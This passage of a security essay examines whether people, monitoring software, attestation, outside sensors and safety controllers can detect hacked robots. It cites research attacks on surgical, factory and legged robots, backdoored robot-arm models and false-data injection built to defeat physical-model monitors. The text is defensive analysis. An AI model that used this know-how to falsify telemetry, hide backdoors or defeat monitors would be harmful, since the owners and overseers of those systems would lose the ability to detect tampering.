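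The February figures also show how little human attention each ride could have received. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants had done nothing but watch, they could have given each ride an average of at most about 106 seconds.

Waymo's assistants wait in a pool until a car's software sends a request, such as a question about how to get around an obstacle or whether the interior is clean. Waymo says they do not continuously monitor "a vehicle or set of vehicles". The company told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that an exchange typically lasts seconds, and that the software usually resolves its question before an assistant answers. The car keeps driving itself throughout and can reject the advice. The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant is therefore not an estimate of how many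 cars one person can watch.

Markey wrote to seven companies that operate autonomous vehicles, and their replies describe different arrangements. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that nobody can remotely steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless trucks. If the design works as described, it removes one way to hijack a truck, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the driving software, because that software already controls the steering.

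Tesla's letter says its assistants may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says its staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car's software requests it.

Someone advising a car remotely can also work with more delay than someone driving it remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay to its assistants in the Philippines is 250 milliseconds. The company considers this acceptable because the car doesn't depend on an assistant to avoid a collision.

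An assistant can still affect what a car does. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But according to Markey's office, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, in a case investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board. All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants step in, so outsiders cannot estimate the cars' neglect time.

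Tampering is hard for remote assistants to detect mainly because the car's own software decides when to request help. An attacker who altered that software could stop it from sending requests, and the assistants would then have no reason to look at the car. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced regulations in April that, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, include licensing and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants. These standards may improve the advice that a car receives, but they don't give anyone the job of checking cars that never request help.

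### Remote drivers can be deceived too

A remote driver depends on a communications link, and an attacker who controls that link can change the commands, the images the driver sees, or both. So the argument that supervising a robot is less direct than driving one arguably compares supervision with an idealised kind of driving.

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, tested such interference on the Raven II, a two-armed research robot for remote surgery. Twenty engineering and computing students used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons, while the researchers interfered with the link.

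| Interference | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|
| Commands arrived out of order | The arms jerked, and operators noticed immediately |
| Commands went missing | Movement became late and jerky, and the robot was almost unusable when 90% were lost |
| Commands and feedback arrived late | The task took about five times as long on average |
| Commands to the graspers changed | Even one altered message had a large effect |
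| Commands for arm position changed slightly | This was the least noticeable change |

Five people rated how hard it was to control the robot's arms while researchers altered their commands. One apparently didn't notice the changes. The other four did but still finished the task, adapting within 1 to 1.5 seconds even when the researchers completely inverted the arms' movements. Random combinations of changes were harder and led people to drop blocks or move the arms out of the permitted area.

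That quick adaptation supports the claim that drivers closely compare commands with effects. But it may also hide an attack, because a driver who can correct a small error without much thought might blame a worn joint and carry on. The participants also knew that an attack might come, which a surgeon would not normally expect. This part of the study had only five participants, so it shows what can happen but is a less reliable guide to how often.

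Bonaci and colleagues expected altered feedback to be harder to detect than altered commands. A surgeon who sees a false picture, or feels a false force through the controls, can respond correctly to it and injure the patient. The surgeon is still comparing each command with its effect, but the effect they see or feel is false. This expectation was a judgement based on how the system works, because the published trials altered the content of commands but not of feedback.

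The researchers could also make the robot ignore the surgeon entirely, or set off its emergency stop and keep it from restarting. These attacks worked because the Raven II accepted correctly formatted commands from any source. The main fix is to encrypt the messages and authenticate them, which means checking that they come from the right sender. In a test, encryption needed about 3 megabytes of extra memory and did not noticeably increase the processor's work. Bonaci and colleagues thought that encrypting all the video might slow the video too much, so they recommended authentication as the minimum for any robot driven over a public network.

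More than a decade later, the Vision 60 robot dog has similar weaknesses. An attacker could join a session without disconnecting the operator, who might not notice the intrusion. If the attacker shut the operator out instead, the operator would notice immediately but couldn't do anything about it through the normal link. INCIBE's July advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), lists no known attacks using these flaws. It still listed no fix in early December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

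These cases show that a person driving a robot may not notice an attack or be able to stop it. They do less to weaken the claim that driving is more direct than supervising, because a supervisor also depends on a link, and false pictures would deceive a supervisor at least as easily as a driver. Authentication would prevent many of the attacks on the Raven II and the Vision 60, and those that rely on live control end when the attacker loses the connection. The driver's advantage is clearest when the link is sound but someone has altered the robot, because the driver can then see that the robot isn't following commands.

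That advantage applies only to noticing an attack. An autonomous robot with no remote steering may still be harder to hijack, so being slower to show signs of an attack doesn't necessarily make it less secure overall.

### Software that watches every robot

Software can also watch a fleet, since autonomous vehicles record large amounts of data and a program can examine all of it without tiring or having to switch between robots. In the warehouse example, a monitoring program could check every robot all the time, while the supervisor can watch each one only 4.8% of the time. The program could also compare the 21 robots and flag any that behaved differently.

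Some companies already do part of this. May Mobility, which operates driverless shuttles, told Markey that a vehicle security centre continuously monitors all the data its vehicles send, along with the systems its assistants use. Waymo and Tesla log their assistants' actions. California's new rules require companies to report more about system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Logs can help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they help people notice it sooner only if somebody or something examines them promptly.

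In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) measured how small a change such software can detect. They added simulated interference to recordings of a Raven II working normally, changing the commands or the joint positions that the robot reported. Their main detector examined the data in 227-millisecond windows. They treated 1 millimetre as the largest acceptable error at the tip of a surgical instrument.

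The detector could pick up a sudden shift of well under 1 millimetre, but it could miss the same shift if it built up gradually. For one joint, the researchers calculated that any drift slower than about 0.77 degrees a second would be too small to detect within a single time window. At half a degree a second, the joint would be 30 degrees out of place after a minute, yet each window would still look normal. A surgeon watching the arm would notice the error long before it grew that large.

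Ordinary wear caused a much slower drift. During six hours of work with a 500-gram load, one joint's reported position moved 0.8 degrees away from its true position as a cable stretched. The main detector missed this too. Zhang and colleagues added an hourly check for slow changes using an external sensor, but they tested it on only one joint.

Making the detector more sensitive would also produce more false alarms. It makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so if one in a thousand were a false alarm, the operating team would get about 16 every hour. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 raised one false alarm a day, somebody would have to look into about 42 an hour, and a real attack might be among them. The monitoring software finds more problems, but its alarms go to the same busy supervisors unless the owner hires people to investigate them.

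One way to supervise a group of robots is to divide the work between people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes large field trials in a DARPA programme, in which one member of a team directed a swarm of ground robots and drones while another, the "swarm health engineer", monitored the communications network and the condition of individual robots. The engineer's job was to find faults, but someone in that role would also be well placed to notice signs of tampering.

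Monitoring software weakens the argument that autonomous robots are harder to watch, because that argument covers only what supervisors see for themselves. With good software and enough people to investigate its alarms, an owner might discover a sudden change in an autonomous robot within seconds. But the same software can monitor a remotely driven robot, so a fair comparison should assume that both have it, and the remotely driven robot still has its operator as a second check. With the Raven II, for example, the surgeon might notice what the software misses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous surgical robot would have no surgeon to do this.

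Monitoring also works only if the data are accurate and reach the people watching the robot. Altered software may falsify the robot's telemetry, and a weapon that is out of contact sends none. Its owner would then have to rely on onboard checks, which an attacker with root access might also be able to change.

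## How well people supervising automation notice faults

The warehouse calculation assumed that a supervisor who glimpses a robot in the wrong aisle will recognise the problem. Research on people who watch automated machines gives several reasons to doubt that. Most of this research is about accidental faults, so it applies to hacked robots only if deliberate faults are about as easy to spot.

### Attention during a long watch

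During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on submarine patrols missed signals on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one small step a second. The pointer jumped two steps at once twelve times in each half-hour, and the volunteers had to press a key each time they saw this happen. In a two-hour session, people missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and at least a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement.

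Mackworth's volunteers had no other task, and they knew what they were looking for. Someone supervising robots may wait years for an attack without knowing what form it will take. In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch for the automation's mistakes, which people also do badly. If the automation fails, the same person has to take over while out of practice.

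*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews later research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation. The board concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. In this respect, a reliable robot is harder to supervise than an unreliable one, which also helps an attacker who installs latent behaviour.

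### The test-car death in Tempe

The board's report covers an accident in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had not been hacked, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a second, in case of a false alarm, and did not alert the operator during that time.

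A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. For 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her final glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. Her account with a video service had been streaming a television show for the entire trip.

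The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the others.

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car sounded an alert that its automated system was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The car gave no useful warning before the crash, and she did not notice a person in the road in time. Altered software could withhold such an alert, just as it could withhold a driverless taxi's requests for help.

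The crash is weaker evidence about the vigilance decrement because the Uber operator had largely stopped trying to watch, whereas Mackworth's volunteers failed despite trying. The board still called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of a machine that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber could have discovered the habit from the cameras in its cars, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the recordings.

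### Accepting the machine's answer

Even an attentive supervisor may accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it against other evidence. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured it in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them to act, and others had no computer help. When the computer failed to flag an event, participants who had its help responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Participants also followed wrong advice from the computer when reliable instruments contradicted it.

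The US Army had the same problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when its Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes both cases, neither of which involved hacking.

On 24 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A second system, which lets friendly aircraft identify themselves, should have caught the error but also failed. The Patriot needed a person's approval to fire. The operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, which killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

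After that, crews kept the Patriots on standby so they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an attack. But the battery was set to fire automatically, so switching it to ready caused it to fire. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it targeted that aircraft. The operator believed a false report here too, but may also have forgotten or not known which mode the battery was in.

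The two shootings made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. That figure leaves out any wrong classifications that operators rejected, so it doesn't measure how often they accepted wrong ones. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot batteries were deployed. This gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target, so even a very rare error could cause a death.

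People did limit the damage. Scharre notes that they regained control quickly once a Patriot had clearly gone wrong, and he doubts that a fully autonomous version would have stopped at two aircraft. His argument is most persuasive for the error that killed the Tornado's crew, which could easily have happened again. A day after that shooting, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the F-16. The fault behind the second shooting was so unusual that it might not have recurred. In both shootings, though, the loss of an aircraft alerted people to the problem, so a supervisor may be much better at preventing a second disaster than the first.

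Automation bias isn't universal. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite sensors. Petrov rejected the report because it was implausible, but an attacker who understands what a supervisor expects to see can make a false report plausible.

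### Losing track of what the machine is doing

People who are not controlling a machine may also stop understanding what it is doing. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The person can still intervene, unlike someone "out of the loop" in the military sense, but no longer knows enough to do it well.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from a computer. When the computer failed, people who had let it make every decision understood the situation less well and took longer to choose for themselves than people who had worked without it. A supervisor who takes over a hacked robot would have the same disadvantage, and would also need to work out which of its readings to believe.

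The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant shows how long noticing a fault can take, even with several people giving it their full attention. A valve that should have closed stayed open and let cooling water escape, and the light that should have shown this also failed. The control room had about 2,000 alarms. According to Scharre, the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve and made some mistakes in the meantime. He doesn't blame them, since they acted on the best information they had.

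Supervisors therefore need time to diagnose a fault as well as notice it. Scharre's measure of risk covers the period from when a system starts to fail until a person corrects it, including the time needed to find out what is wrong. On Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, but they and the ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source.

### One commander and a hundred robots

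The best evidence for a more optimistic view comes from OFFSET, the DARPA programme whose trials included a "swarm health engineer". Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied a different OFFSET team during the programme's final exercise, at an Army training site in November 2021.

One person at a time commanded the swarm through a virtual reality headset, from a room with no view of the robots. On the main days of the study, the swarm had 81 to 93 real drones and ground vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building, and software chose suitable robots and planned their routes. The robots returned by themselves when their batteries ran low.

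The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours, were above the threshold for overload. This is impressive because in laboratory studies of supervision, even a handful of drones can be too many.

But the study had only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Its workload estimates also had a serious gap. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in the visual part with an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, even though watching the swarm was probably the most demanding part of the job. Other team members, who stood in the field as safety spotters and changed batteries, might also have seen a robot misbehave.

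More importantly for security, Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload, not whether the commander noticed faults. People can miss faults even when their workload is light. In Tempe, the operator had so little to do that she could watch television. During one OFFSET shift, network problems delayed the robots' position reports by at least half a minute, and the commander kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," he said afterwards. He knew the positions were out of date, but he would have had no such clue if the reports had been false and arrived on time. The study is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 100 robots, but it doesn't show whether that person would notice if one of them had changed.

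### Experiments in which people faced an attack

A few researchers have tested how people respond to simulated attacks. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports on 30 student pilots who flew a simulated Cessna while its instruments showed false data. The pilots were flying the aircraft themselves, so the task was closer to remote driving than to supervising a robot.

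Each pilot faced three situations. In one, false headings and distances led the aircraft towards the wrong airport. In another, they led it towards the wrong runway in bad weather. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero shortly after take-off. The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 2.4 kilometres in that time.

Beginners averaged 52.3 seconds and the most advanced students 42. Durieux and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but the threshold they give for the test doesn't fit a comparison of 30 pilots in three groups, so the evidence is weaker than it looks, though the difference may be real. The pilots spent about 71% of their viewing time on the group of displays that carried the false data. In the first situation, a moving map still showed the aircraft's true position because the simulator could not falsify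 it.

The pilots noticed that something was wrong, but all seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. More experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when unsure. The simulation left out air traffic control and all automatic warnings, so real pilots would have had more help. They might also have taken the situation more seriously than students in a simulator.

A supervisor who blames a robot's odd turn on a dirty sensor may clean the sensor, restart the robot and send it back to work. That is a sensible response to an ordinary fault, but if the robot has been hacked, it could leave the altered software in place. The owner would also have no reason to check the other robots in the fleet.

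Researchers at Duke University had better results when they gave people a specific way to check for attacks. In their simulation, one person supervises several drones, and an attacker may feed a drone false GPS positions. The person can compare the drone's camera view with a map to check its reported position. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* that people and software could feasibly detect such attacks together. People used two main strategies, which did not differ significantly in accuracy.

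Checking every drone constantly would take up the attention that autonomy is supposed to save. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) therefore worked on protocols in which the operator confirms a drone's position only occasionally. They assumed an attacker who tries to stay hidden while pushing the drone off its path, so the timing of the checks matters.

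These participants had advantages that most supervisors lack. Detecting attacks was part of their task, and they knew what evidence to compare. The attacker also changed only the GPS position, so the video was still accurate. An attacker who had reprogrammed the drone might be able to falsify the video too. The Duke work is still encouraging because it suggests that a supervisor with a definite question to answer can do better than one told only to watch for anything strange.

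### Faults that an attacker designs

An accidental fault may happen to look ordinary, but an attacker can choose one that does and test it on people first. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes road patches, made to look like dirt, that mislead the software that keeps a car in its lane. Without mentioning security, the researchers showed driving scenes to 100 people with driving experience and asked when they would take over from the car. They tried three versions of the patch, some designed to be more conspicuous than others, and two of them seemed as innocent to drivers as a normal clean patch of road.

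The participants were answering a survey about edited images. In a moving car, some might have reacted once it began to drift. The patch is also a form of spoofing rather than reprogramming, but someone planning to reprogram a robot could use the same method, trying several kinds of misbehaviour on volunteers and keeping the one that people most often ignored.

An attacker can also target the supervisor directly. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of threats to remotely driven four-legged robots, treats attacks on the operator as a separate class. They include showing false content on the display, altering the delay in the link and causing cybersickness, the nausea some people get from virtual reality. One possible defence is to detect that the operator is unwell and let the robot take over. But according to the survey, an attacker might then make the operator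 ill on purpose to force this switch and exploit the robot's less capable autonomous mode.

The weaknesses found in research on accidents should therefore also apply to attacks. Attention fades during a long watch whatever eventually goes wrong, and a person who trusts a robot's reports will trust false ones too. But when a skilled attacker wants to stay hidden, people probably notice faults less often than the measured rates suggest, because those rates come from faults that weren't designed to escape notice. Mackworth didn't make his double jumps look like single ones, and nobody chose the Patriot's errors to suit its operators' habits.

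These findings may be too pessimistic for other attackers. The strangers who shouted through Ecovacs vacuums didn't try to hide, and their victims noticed at once. Some harms are also impossible to disguise for long, such as a weapon shooting down friendly aircraft. If the robot still obeys, a supervisor has a reasonable chance of stopping such an attack from happening again. Subtler changes could go unnoticed for months, such as a delivery robot arriving a little late because it now stops to photograph certain houses.

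## Checking a robot that may misreport its own state

If a delivery robot starts arriving late, its owner will probably check its log to see where it went. The robot's own software writes that log, so an intruder who has altered the route can often alter the log too, making a stop outside someone's house look like a delay in traffic. Stuxnet deceived people in the same way, by replaying earlier sensor readings.

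To check a robot that may misreport its own state, an owner needs evidence that an attacker can't change. It might come from a digital signature, a security chip, a camera on the wall or a wire that runs straight to the motors. The owner still has to trust some part of each arrangement, and an attacker who knows which part can target it.

### An inaccurate arm and a false screen

In 2017, researchers from the Politecnico di Milano and the security firm Trend Micro attacked an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed factory arm that works inside a cage. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, reports flaws that let an outsider on the factory network take over the arm's main computer without a valid password. The researchers used this access for two attacks.

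One attack made the arm less accurate. A controller keeps an arm on its path by measuring how far each joint is from where it should be and correcting it in proportion to the error. The researchers halved the strength of that correction for one joint by changing a number in a settings file. They then programmed the arm to move in a straight line. Its path differed from the normal one by less than 2 millimetres.

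They judged that a 2-millimetre error could ruin a part in some kinds of machining, but they didn't measure a defect in any product. Their judgement is plausible, though an error of that size would hardly matter for an arm that stacks boxes.

The other attack altered the software of the teach pendant, the handheld unit with a touchscreen and joystick that workers use to control the arm. The screen showed the arm in manual mode with its motors off when it was in automatic mode with its motors on. In manual mode, the arm moves only while the worker holds down a switch on the pendant. A worker who believed the screen could therefore let go of the switch, walk up to the arm and expect it to stay still. The researchers did not test how workers would respond.

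The researchers did not combine the attacks, and the less accurate arm still reported its position correctly. They measured the error with position data from the controller, so anyone who compared those data with the programmed path could have found the error. An intruder who also falsified the data would have removed that clue. The controller's software also checked speed and position, but Quarta and colleagues found that an intruder who could rewrite the software could easily bypass those checks.

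ABB patched or mitigated the flaws before the paper came out. The team also surveyed people who work with industrial robots. The sample was very small, but more than half of the 20 who replied did not consider a cyberattack realistic. Someone who holds this view has little reason to doubt what a pendant shows.

### Signed updates and secure start-up

A digital signature lets a robot check who produced a file. The maker creates the signature with a secret private key, and the robot checks it with a matching public key. If anyone alters the file, the signature is no longer valid. A robot that requires signed updates refuses to install a file that fails this check. Secure start-up repeats the check whenever the robot turns on. A small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running.

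The ABB pendant accepted the false screen because it did not check software signatures. Signing the pendant's software would have blocked that attack, but signing programs alone would not have protected the arm's accuracy. The researchers altered the accuracy "without changing the program code", according to Trend Micro's *Industrial Router Risks in the Industry 4.0 Ecosystem*. Quarta and colleagues therefore recommend signing settings files as well. ABB had encrypted some of these files, but anyone who studied the controller's firmware could work out the keys.

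Factories also write their own robot programs, which the maker can't sign in advance. Quarta and colleagues suggest that the maker give each customer a certificate for signing programs that run only on that customer's robots. Workers could still test unsigned programs in manual mode, because the robot would require a signature only to run a program in automatic mode. This is a sensible compromise as long as an intruder can't change the mode.

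Signatures don't detect changes that an attacker makes in working memory after start-up. They also don't stop someone from reinstalling an old, properly signed version with a known flaw, unless the robot refuses to go back to earlier versions. The owner has to trust the program in permanent memory and trust the maker to protect its private key, because anyone who steals that key can sign any program.

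### Asking a security chip what is running

Secure start-up can keep altered software from running, but it doesn't give the owner any proof from a distance. Remote attestation does. It requires a security chip in the robot, holding a private key that the robot's other software can't read. The owner or maker runs a separate computer, the verifier, which has a list of fingerprints for approved software. The check then works as follows:

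1. As the robot starts, each program computes the fingerprint of the next one before running it and sends the result to the chip.
2. The chip adds each fingerprint to a record. Software can add to this record but can't erase anything from it until the robot restarts.
3. The verifier sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the number together with the record, and the robot sends back the result.
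5. The verifier checks the signature, makes sure the number is the one it sent, and compares the record with its list.

The random number prevents an intruder from resending a reply saved before the break-in, because the old reply would contain an old number. If the robot started with an altered program, that program's fingerprint is already in the record. Even an intruder with root access can't remove the fingerprint or sign a false record. The intruder can block the reply, but an owner who expects one every hour will notice its absence. Missing replies are a less useful warning for a military robot that is often out of contact, because its silence is normal.

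Attestation describes what the robot loaded, so it can miss an attacker who later exploits a running program and changes only its working memory. Some data also have no fixed approved version, such as a warehouse robot's map, which may change every day. A false wall on the map could send the robot down a different aisle. The owner also has to trust the chip, the first program that computes a fingerprint, and the verifier. An attacker who broke into the verifier could add the altered software to the approved list.

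### An approved model can still be harmful

A person can read a conventional program's code before approving its fingerprint, but people usually approve a learned model because it did well in tests. A backdoored model can do well in those tests too.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on two industrial arms, one made by FANUC. The arms sorted objects or placed them in boxes, and a physical trigger made them choose the wrong target or the wrong box. The paper reports how often the attack worked and how often the arms still did their normal work, and every count was at least eight successes in ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, but the results fit the earlier experiments on laboratory arms.

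The model file is the same before and after the trigger appears, so attestation would correctly confirm that the approved file was running both when the arm sorted objects properly and when it put them in the wrong box. Attestation can prove which file the robot loaded, but not that the file is harmless.

If a model keeps learning after delivery, its fingerprint changes, just as it does after fine-tuning. A verifier that accepts only the original file will then reject a healthy robot, but if it accepts whatever the robot has learned, the check can no longer show whether someone has tampered with the model. The maker can avoid this by training new versions on its own computers, testing them and releasing each as a signed update, though the robots would then adapt more slowly.

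Attestation is still useful for a robot with a learned model, because it prevents an intruder from swapping the model file unnoticed. However, it does not detect tampering that happened before the file was approved. To catch that, someone has to examine what the model does, for instance with a judge that reads its plans, as PROTEA does.

### Comparing movement with a physical model

Monitoring software can use the commands a robot receives, the weight of its parts and the strength of its motors to predict how it should move. If the reported movement differs too much from the prediction, the monitor raises an alarm. This can reveal altered software that nobody has seen before, because the monitor checks for movement that doesn't fit the commands.

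An attacker may be able to defeat this check by falsifying both commands and reports so that they agree. Suppose a controller commands an arm to move 100 millimetres. An attacker on the link between them increases this to 120, and the arm moves 120. The attacker then scales the arm's report back down to 100, so the difference between the predicted and reported movement is zero.

*Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* (2024) tested this kind of attack on a FANUC arm drawing a smiley face under remote control. One version changed the scale of the movements and another mirrored them. The attacker didn't need to know how the controller worked. The arm does have to look simple from the controller's side, with a separate speed command for each joint, which the paper describes as common for industrial robots. The attacker also has to keep the arm within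 its reach, or the arm will report a fault. The paper includes a detector, but the success it reports was against a different attack, which it classes as detectable.

A physical model also misses harmful acts that involve ordinary movements. For example, an arm that puts a part in the wrong box may follow its commands perfectly. The owner also has to trust the position readings and the computer that runs the monitor. If that computer is the robot's own controller, an intruder with root access may be able to alter both the readings and the monitor.

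### Sensors outside the robot

An overhead camera can show where a robot arm is even if the arm misreports its position. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) uses video to estimate the state of robots in automated production and detect cyberattacks on them. Other researchers have used the sound of an arm to detect intrusions. A factory can also measure finished parts on separate equipment, which may be the simplest way to find out that an arm has become less accurate.

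A camera may miss small errors in a robot arm's position. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers two metres of factory floor, each pixel covers about a millimetre, so the error in the ABB experiment would shift the arm's image by less than two pixels. Careful image processing can detect movements smaller than a pixel, but vibration and changing light make this harder. A closer camera would show the error more clearly but cover less of the floor.

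Outside sensors are easier to install around a fixed arm than along a delivery robot's route. They help only if the monitor knows what the robot should be doing and an intruder can't tamper with them too. A camera on the same network as the robot, with the same password, adds little protection. The owner has to trust the camera, its connection and the computer that interprets its pictures.

### Why most alarms would be false

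Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. The detector in *TMT*, for example, caught 83.4% of the runs in which one backdoor was triggered, but it also flagged 8.6% of normal runs.

Suppose a factory's robots complete a million runs, and an attack affects 100 of them. The detector would catch about 83 of those. It would also raise false alarms in 8.6% of the other 999,900 runs, or about 86,000, so only about one alarm in 1,030 would be real.

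In general, if *p* is the share of runs with an attack, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of normal runs that set it off:

share of alarms that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the same detector and a million runs, the result changes greatly with the frequency of attacks:

| Runs with an attack | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
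|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 417,000 | 43,000 | 90.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,340 | 85,140 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 85,991 | 0.1% |

If an attack affects one run in 10,000, half of the detector's alarms would be real only if it caught as many attacks as before and raised a false alarm in just one normal run in about 12,000.

False alarms are expensive if each one stops a production line, and a factory would soon switch off a detector that kept stopping the line. Quarta and colleagues quote a FANUC executive as saying that unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 a minute in lost profit.

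A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a camera system examines every run that sets off the detector, confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 75 real alarms and 860 false ones would remain, so one in 12 would be real. People could plausibly investigate that many, though the two checks together would miss eight more attacks than the detector alone. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the robot's own telemetry, one false report could defeat both.

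### A safety controller that does less

A separate safety controller enforces a few limits, such as a top speed, and cuts power to the motors if the robot breaks one. The ABB arm does this with a safety board made mostly of relays and fixed circuits, which users can't reprogram. Such a device can stop a dangerous movement without determining whether a bug, a backdoor or an intruder caused it.

It misses any harm that stays within the limits. A robot arm can weld a car badly at a permitted speed, and a delivery robot can photograph houses without entering a forbidden area.

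The owner has to trust the safety controller's settings and the sensors connected to it. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) demonstrated an attack on a UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots. After gaining root access, the attackers disabled the arm's default safety configuration, locked its screen and encrypted its programs. Safety limits offer little protection if an intruder can change them from the computer they have taken over.

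Physical separation makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. TRITON, malware that researchers discovered in 2017, targeted a safety system at an industrial site in the Middle East (Pogliani et al., 2019). The target was not a robot, but the case shows that capable attackers do target equipment whose only purpose is to prevent accidents.

### A stop button with its own wire

A stop button lets a person halt the robot without relying on its software, but the person has to notice the problem first. On the ABB arm, the pendant's emergency stop is wired to the safety board, so falsifying the screen doesn't disable the button. But if the screen falsely shows that the motors are off, a worker might see no reason to press it. Quarta and colleagues also warn that a person may react too slowly to a sudden movement.

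Some manufacturers put stop functions in software or sell wireless pendants, which may let an intruder block the stop signal or send it repeatedly to keep the robot from working. Bonaci and colleagues found that an intruder could misuse the Raven II surgical robot's emergency stop with a single network message. ABB's YuMi, an arm that works beside people without a cage, uses software to switch between manual and automatic mode. Quarta and colleagues found signs in its code that an intruder could change the mode without the worker's involvement, though they had no YuMi to test.

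A stop button has to be within someone's reach, which is easy to arrange in a factory but difficult for a robot on a distant road. Cutting the power is also the wrong response for some machines, such as a drone in flight. Where the button suits the machine, the owner still has to trust its wiring, the relays that cut the power and the judgement of the person nearby. The altered software will still be there when someone switches the robot back on.

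### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will make some of these protections compulsory for new machines from 20 January 2027. Makers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. A machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Its control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Any required emergency stop must work in every operating mode.

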